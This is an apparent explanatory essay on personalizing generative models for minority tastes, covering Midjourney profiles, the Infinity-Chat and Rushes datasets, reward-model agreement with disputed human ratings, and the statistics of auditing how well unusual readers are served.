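A voice profile describes how someone writes, which can differ greatly from what that person likes to read. A novelist may write short, dry sentences and read long, ornate fantasy. The assistant should imitate the novelist's own prose when helping with the next chapter, but not when writing a story for the novelist to read for pleasure.

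In the three-story example, suppose a user writes stories like S but loves reading P. A profile built from the user's drafts would make S even more likely, and adding more drafts would make the mistake worse. A service could avoid this by asking users whether they wrote an uploaded text or enjoyed reading it.

A user's writing samples also contain habits the user would like to lose. A faithful voice profile copies these habits, such as an overused phrase, but a writer who asks for help may want prose better than the sample.

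Memory can also cause a writing assistant to treat a single request as a general preference. If a user asks for a cheerful bedtime story for a child and the assistant saves a note that the user "likes gentle, happy endings," that note would affect every later request, even though the user may not want cheerful stories in general. Midjourney's separate profiles reduce this problem for images, since a user can keep one for children's illustrations and another for horror posters.

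### Can steering serve minority tastes?

Steering has a clear advantage for people with unusual tastes, because an instruction or a mood board works the same way however many people want the result. The developer doesn't have to sort users into groups, decide how many groups there are or give each one a share of the votes.

But people can only ask for what they know and can describe. Spangher and colleagues found that some of taste is tacit, so even a long list of instructions may omit much of what makes a story appealing. Choosing between examples helps because people don't have to describe what they like. Midjourney's Style Creator now uses this method for single styles. Users pick from a grid of sample images, and most styles settle after 5 to 10 rounds. Users can judge each new picture in a moment, but fiction has no equivalent that is nearly as quick.

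Shared codes also help people discover tastes they couldn't have described. A user who finds a strange, appealing picture can use the profile that produced it. The niji・journey team wonders whether this sharing will make people's tastes more alike or spread the odder ones faster, and either seems possible.

Steering also requires a generator that can still produce what the user wants. Suppose, as a simplification, that a profile multiplies each story's chance by a factor that depends on the user's taste. The starting model writes S, P and Q equally often, so any profile that favors P over S makes P more common than S. After tuning on the pooled score at β = 0.05, S is about 55 times as common as P, so the profile has to favor P by a factor of about 55 to make them equally common. At β = 0.02, the factor is about 23,000.

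A strong enough profile could in principle still recover P, but a profile estimated from a few dozen ratings is uncertain, and scaling it up also scales up its errors. This problem appeared in practice with DanceFlux, which often failed to make ugly pictures on request. A developer who offers steering therefore still has reason to keep the underlying model varied.

niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026), published on November 24, explains that users want a range of options before they know what they want and consistency once they have decided. Niji 7 tended to draw the same character whenever someone typed the same words. Niji 8, the latest version, tries to meet both needs by giving varied results for short prompts and narrower ones for long prompts, on the theory that people who write more have a clearer idea of what they want. The developers delayed the release until users had another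 way to keep a character consistent. Varying results by prompt length is sensible, but it can give too much variety to someone who writes a short prompt and knows exactly what they want.

### When a profile keeps users in the past

A profile records a user's earlier choices, so it can hold back someone whose taste is changing. This risk is greatest when the profile also determines what the user sees.

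Suppose a user likes two styles equally, and a service makes pictures in each style in proportion to the likes that style has already received. If each style starts with one like and the user likes every picture, early luck decides the outcome. The long-run share of either style is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a 40% chance that one style will end up with more than 80% of the pictures. The profile would then look like strong evidence of a preference the user never had.

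Midjourney's design limits this loop. Liking pictures on the site affects the general profile only very slightly, and named profiles not at all, according to niji・journey's *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025). Users can also switch personalization off or start a new profile. Showing rejected types again, which Branwen complained about, was a poor use of a rater's time, but a system that never did so could not detect a change in the rater's taste.

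Some measures of personalization reward a system for staying close to a user's existing taste. In *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, Abdal, Burgess and colleagues propose that a system succeeds if a judge can't tell its picture from something a given person might plausibly create or share. Their system finds a user's earlier posts that resemble the new request and adds elements from them to the prompt. It needs no retraining and takes a fraction of a second.

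They also propose an automatic score for the rewritten prompts. A prompt's match with a description of the person counts for 20% of the score, and its closeness to the captions of that person's past images counts for 60%. Half of that 60% depends on how closely a mixture of the captions' embeddings can reproduce the new prompt's embedding. If v is the new prompt's embedding and v′ is the nearest such mixture, the measure is the cosine of the angle between v and v′. It equals 1 when the prompt contains nothing new and falls as the prompt departs from what the person has tried before.

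The remaining 20% rewards novelty, but the basic version only checks for three-word sequences copied from a past caption, so a familiar idea in new words would get full marks for both novelty and resemblance. This is reasonable for testing imitation, but as a training target it would discourage the kind of surprise that can change someone's taste. Abdal and colleagues built their benchmark from 10,000 invented people because real users' data are private, so it can't measure whether users get bored.

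Profiles can also tie users to a company. Thousands of ratings on Midjourney produce a code that works only on Midjourney, and sometimes only with one model. niji・journey released Niji 7 without personalization, which it postponed until the new model had its own rating task, so people who relied on their profiles had to wait or stay with an older version. Users can keep copies of their instructions, writing samples and mood board pictures, so these are easier to move to another service. For example, a novelist who switches assistants can upload the same chapters right away.

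## Infinity-Chat: measuring whether minority readers are served

Midjourney's founder said that 95% of testers rated the personalized version significantly better than the standard one. The other 5% might have been ordinary users who happened to get poor pictures, or they might have shared a taste that the system served badly. An average can't distinguish these cases, so a developer needs many people's judgments of the same outputs and a record of who gave each one. Infinity-Chat, a dataset of chatbot prompts and ratings, has many judgments of each output. Rushes, a collection of choices from interactive stories, records successive choices by the same people.

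### How alike are the answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 prompts from real chatbot users that allow many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. About 58% of the prompts asked for creative content.

The researchers had more than 70 models answer 100 of these prompts 50 times each, and they report 25 of the models in detail. They measured how similar two answers were by comparing their embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. If models are this alike, a reader who dislikes one model's stories gains little by switching to another.

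Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scale makes answers look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as a reference point, and these score only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a length and a tone, so they score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. In the original data, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

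Nobody knows how varied people's answers to these prompts would be. Most models compare time to a river, but people have made the same comparison since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers but did not use the responses because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also tested fifteen models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the newer generation was no more varied on this measure. However, the test used requests for metaphors on twelve topics instead of the Infinity-Chat prompts, and Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

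### Do reward models follow human ratings when people disagree?

The more unusual part of Infinity-Chat is its ratings. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 750 answers, and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs of answers. In total, 2,296 people made 31,250 judgments. LiteraryTaste, by comparison, had three readers for each pair.

The researchers then checked how closely the scores from six reward models and four AI judges followed the average human rating. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The "most disputed" answers are those whose ratings were spread most evenly over the scale.

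| Answers | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| 120 most disputed | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| 60 most disputed | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| 30 most disputed | About 0 | 0.070 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models judge answers less well when people disagree about them, possibly because the models' training data favored answers people agreed on. HPSv3's filter for agreement would have the same effect with images.

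The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With 30 answers, a correlation has a standard error of almost 0.2. The result also depends on how one defines disagreement. When disagreement is measured by comparing majority and minority ratings, the reward models' correlation for the 30 most disputed answers was 0.378, higher than for the full set.

A statistical effect could also explain much of the drop. Answers that nearly everyone rates 5 or nearly everyone rates 1 aren't disputed, so the disputed answers have averages closer to the middle. Correlations shrink when the values being predicted vary less. If the average ratings of the disputed answers varied half as much as those of the full set, a correlation of 0.33 would fall to about 0.17 even if the models' errors stayed the same size. The same applies to the pairs. GPT-4o's correlation with human preferences fell from 0.239 to 0.032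 when the researchers kept only the most disputed 65% of pairs, but that removed the pairs with the clearest winners.

The test also measures how well models predict the average rating. A reward model could predict that average perfectly without accounting for readers who disagree with it. Studying a minority would require following its members from item to item, but each person gave only about 14 judgments. If 5% of people share a taste, there is also a 28% chance that none of the 25 raters has it. All the raters had English as their first language, so some minorities were missing.

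### Rushes: choices made in play

Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026), in *Rushes*, followed people for longer, though still not for long. (This Xu works at Microsoft and is not the Xu who led *ImageReward*.) They used GPT-4o to write six branching stories with pictures, video and narration. At each branch, the player picks what happens next, usually from four options. The dataset contains 44,226 choices by 8,167 players. Each player has a lasting identifier, and the log records the rejected options and the time taken.

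The players were unpaid volunteers from an Xbox testing program. Paid raters finish the task however dull the stories are, but these players could leave, so staying was a sign of interest. An average playthrough lasted 5.4 choices, although each story reached its first stopping point after four. Players' choices also affect their own characters, so someone may rate a tragic turn as better writing but still not want it to happen in their story.

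Choices made in play also have limits as evidence of taste. A player may pick an option out of curiosity, or because it seems likely to succeed, without thinking it makes the better story. All the options came from one model, so players' choices reveal more about their preferences in plot than in prose. The people who left early or never joined may have the most unusual tastes.

Xu and colleagues trained several methods on the first 80% of each player's choices and tested them on the rest, 8,293 choices in all.

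| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, from players' past choices | 37.7% |
| Most popular option | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 with the player's history | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o with the player's history | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 without the history | 30.9% |
| Random choice | 25.4% |

Matrix factorization finds patterns across players and options, much as PReF does with its table of votes. Its lead over popularity is about 111 choices, and the confidence intervals overlap. The lead came entirely from people who had played a single game. For those who had played more, popularity did better, 37.8% to 36.8%. If a longer history revealed a stable taste, one would expect matrix factorization to do better for these players. The researchers suggest that active players may deliberately try things they haven't chosen before.

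Taste also seemed to transfer poorly between stories. Predictions were 38.9% accurate when a player had a history in the same game, but only 29.1% accurate when the history came from other games. Part of that gap probably arises because players without a history in a game are often making their first choices in it, and those are harder to predict. Popularity predicted only about 30% of opening choices, compared with 42% of choices at the fourth level down.

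### Four ways to score a service

The popularity result also measures how well readers are served. If the stories had always taken the most popular turn, players would have got the turn they wanted about 36% of the time. An audit could report the share of readers who get their first choice, along with the mean value and the value to the worst-off group. The table applies all three measures to the three-story example, with the original values.

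| What readers get | Mean value | Worst-off camp | Get their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| S for everyone | 0.55 | 0.50 | 10% |
| P for everyone | 0.475 | 0 | 45% |
| P 45%, Q 45%, S 10%, at random | 0.48 | 0.33 | 41.5% |
| P or Q, matched to the reader | 0.95 | 0.50 | 90% |

Of the three single stories, S is best on the first two measures, but it is the first choice of only one reader in ten. An auditor who looked only at first choices would prefer P for everyone, though half of all readers like it least. An auditor who looked only at the worst-off camp would see no difference between giving everyone S and matching stories to readers, because the lowest score is 0.50 in both cases. The small camp that loves S gets that score under matching, and the other camps get it when everyone is given S.

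The measures also need different data. The first-choice measure requires only rankings, but the other two require a way to compare how much different readers enjoy a story.

Calibration, the last measure, measures how closely the predicted split of opinion matches the real one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses it to train a set of scorers, but an auditor can apply it to any system that predicts votes. However, it tests only the predictions, not the stories. For example, a pooled Bradley-Terry score correctly predicts that S will beat P by 55% to 45%, so it is perfectly calibrated, but a generator tuned on that score with a low β still writes S for everyone.

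Checking calibration separately for each group would reveal the problem. The pooled score predicts that 45% of P's admirers will choose P over S, but all of them do.

### How an average rises while a minority loses

Suppose 5% of readers share an unusual taste. After an update, the share of satisfied readers rises from 70% to 75% in the majority but falls from 60% to 20% in the minority. Overall satisfaction still rises, from 69.5% to 72.3%. With a minority this small, a gain of just over two points in the majority is enough to offset the minority's 40-point loss in the overall figure. If the minority then stops using the service, satisfaction among the remaining users rises again, to 75%.

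Win rates also count how many readers prefer the new version, not how much they gain or lose. Suppose the old generator writes S, P and Q equally often, and the new one always writes S. The new version wins 53.3% of blind comparisons, counting ties as half, but the share of readers who get their favorite falls from 33% to 10%. If readers find S dull, so that a second choice is worth 0.2, the mean value also falls, from 0.40 to 0.28.

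Public leaderboards such as Arena turn comparisons like these into one score per model, so the new version would move up. A leaderboard also reflects only the people who choose to vote. The maintainers could publish separate results for different groups of voters, but would need enough votes from each.

### How many readers an audit needs

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reader was satisfied, the number of independent judgments needed is

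n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the true share of satisfied readers, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. n is largest when p = 0.5, so for a margin of 5 percentage points it is at most 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384.

All 384 judgments have to come from the minority, so for a 5% minority the auditor needs a random sample of about 7,700 people. Infinity-Chat's 2,296 raters would include about 115 members of such a minority, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The players in Rushes would include about 408, which is just enough, but they picked plot turns and did not report whether they were satisfied.

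If each reader gives several judgments, the auditor needs fewer people but more judgments in total, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With m judgments per reader and a correlation of c between any two of a reader's judgments, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the auditor needs about 2,840 people and 28,400 judgments.

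Measuring the effect of an update takes even more people. The difference between two independent estimates has twice the variance of either, so a margin of 5 points on the difference requires 768 minority judgments for each version. Getting all 1,536 would take a random sample of about 30,700 people. Having the same people judge both versions would reduce the number needed.

A large company could afford this many readings. Reading a 2,000-word story takes eight minutes, so 7,700 readings would cost about $20,000 to $51,000 at the hourly rates paid to the LiteraryTaste readers. Recruiting members of the minority directly would be much cheaper, if the auditor knows how to find them.

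Minority readers are hard to identify, even with an accurate questionnaire. Suppose a questionnaire sorts 95% of people correctly. Of 10,000 people, 500 belong to the minority, and the questionnaire identifies 475 of them. But it also wrongly places 475 of the other 9,500 in the minority, so half of the people it labels as minority readers are not. If 20% of the real minority and 75% of everyone else are satisfied, the auditor will measure 47.5% satisfaction among minority readers instead of 20%. Background is also an imperfect label, as Marco and colleagues showed with their reader clusters.

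### Can AI models stand in for readers?

A developer could instead ask an AI model to play thousands of readers, which would cost very little, but the model may not reproduce tastes that differ from the majority's.

Rushes offers some evidence from a test in which GPT-5 used particular people's earlier choices to predict what they would choose next. GPT-5 was right 34.2% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the most popular option. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 improved accuracy by only 0.3 points, although models have advanced a great deal since then.

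GPT-5 must often have predicted something other than the majority's choice, because a model that always predicted that choice would have scored 36.4%. The figures therefore don't support Xu and colleagues' interpretation that even very capable models default to majority preferences. The popularity rule also had an advantage because it used other players' choices at the same branching point, which GPT-5 apparently did not see. GPT-5 did learn something from the player's own earlier choices, since having them raised its score by 3.3 points.

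Like an average win rate, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts minority taste. The popularity rule always predicts the most popular option, so it was wrong on the 64% of test choices where players picked something else. GPT-5 had lower overall accuracy than the rule, but it may have predicted some of those choices correctly, which would make it a better guide to unusual players. Xu and colleagues don't report GPT-5's accuracy on those choices, but anyone with the predictions could calculate it.

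Results from chatbots are a reason for caution, since personalization appeared to help simulated PRISM participants much more than real ones.

Simulating more readers doesn't correct a biased simulation. Suppose again that 20% of minority readers and 75% of everyone else are satisfied, and that 30% of the time, a model playing minority readers answers as the majority would. The estimated share of minority readers who are satisfied will be 36.5%. With 10,000 simulated readers, the margin of error is less than one point, but the estimate is still 16.5 points too high.

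An auditor can correct the bias by asking some real readers the same questions as their simulated counterparts. The more often the two agree, the fewer real judgments the auditor needs. If the correlation between their answers is c, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − c². When about half of readers are satisfied and errors in both directions are equally common, a simulation that matches 90% of readers' answers has a correlation of 0.8, which reduces the 384 real judgments to about 138. One that matches 62%, roughly the accuracy of LiteraryTaste's simpler personal models, reduces them only to about 362. The auditor has to measure agreement within the minority, because a simulation that is accurate for most readers may be inaccurate for that group.
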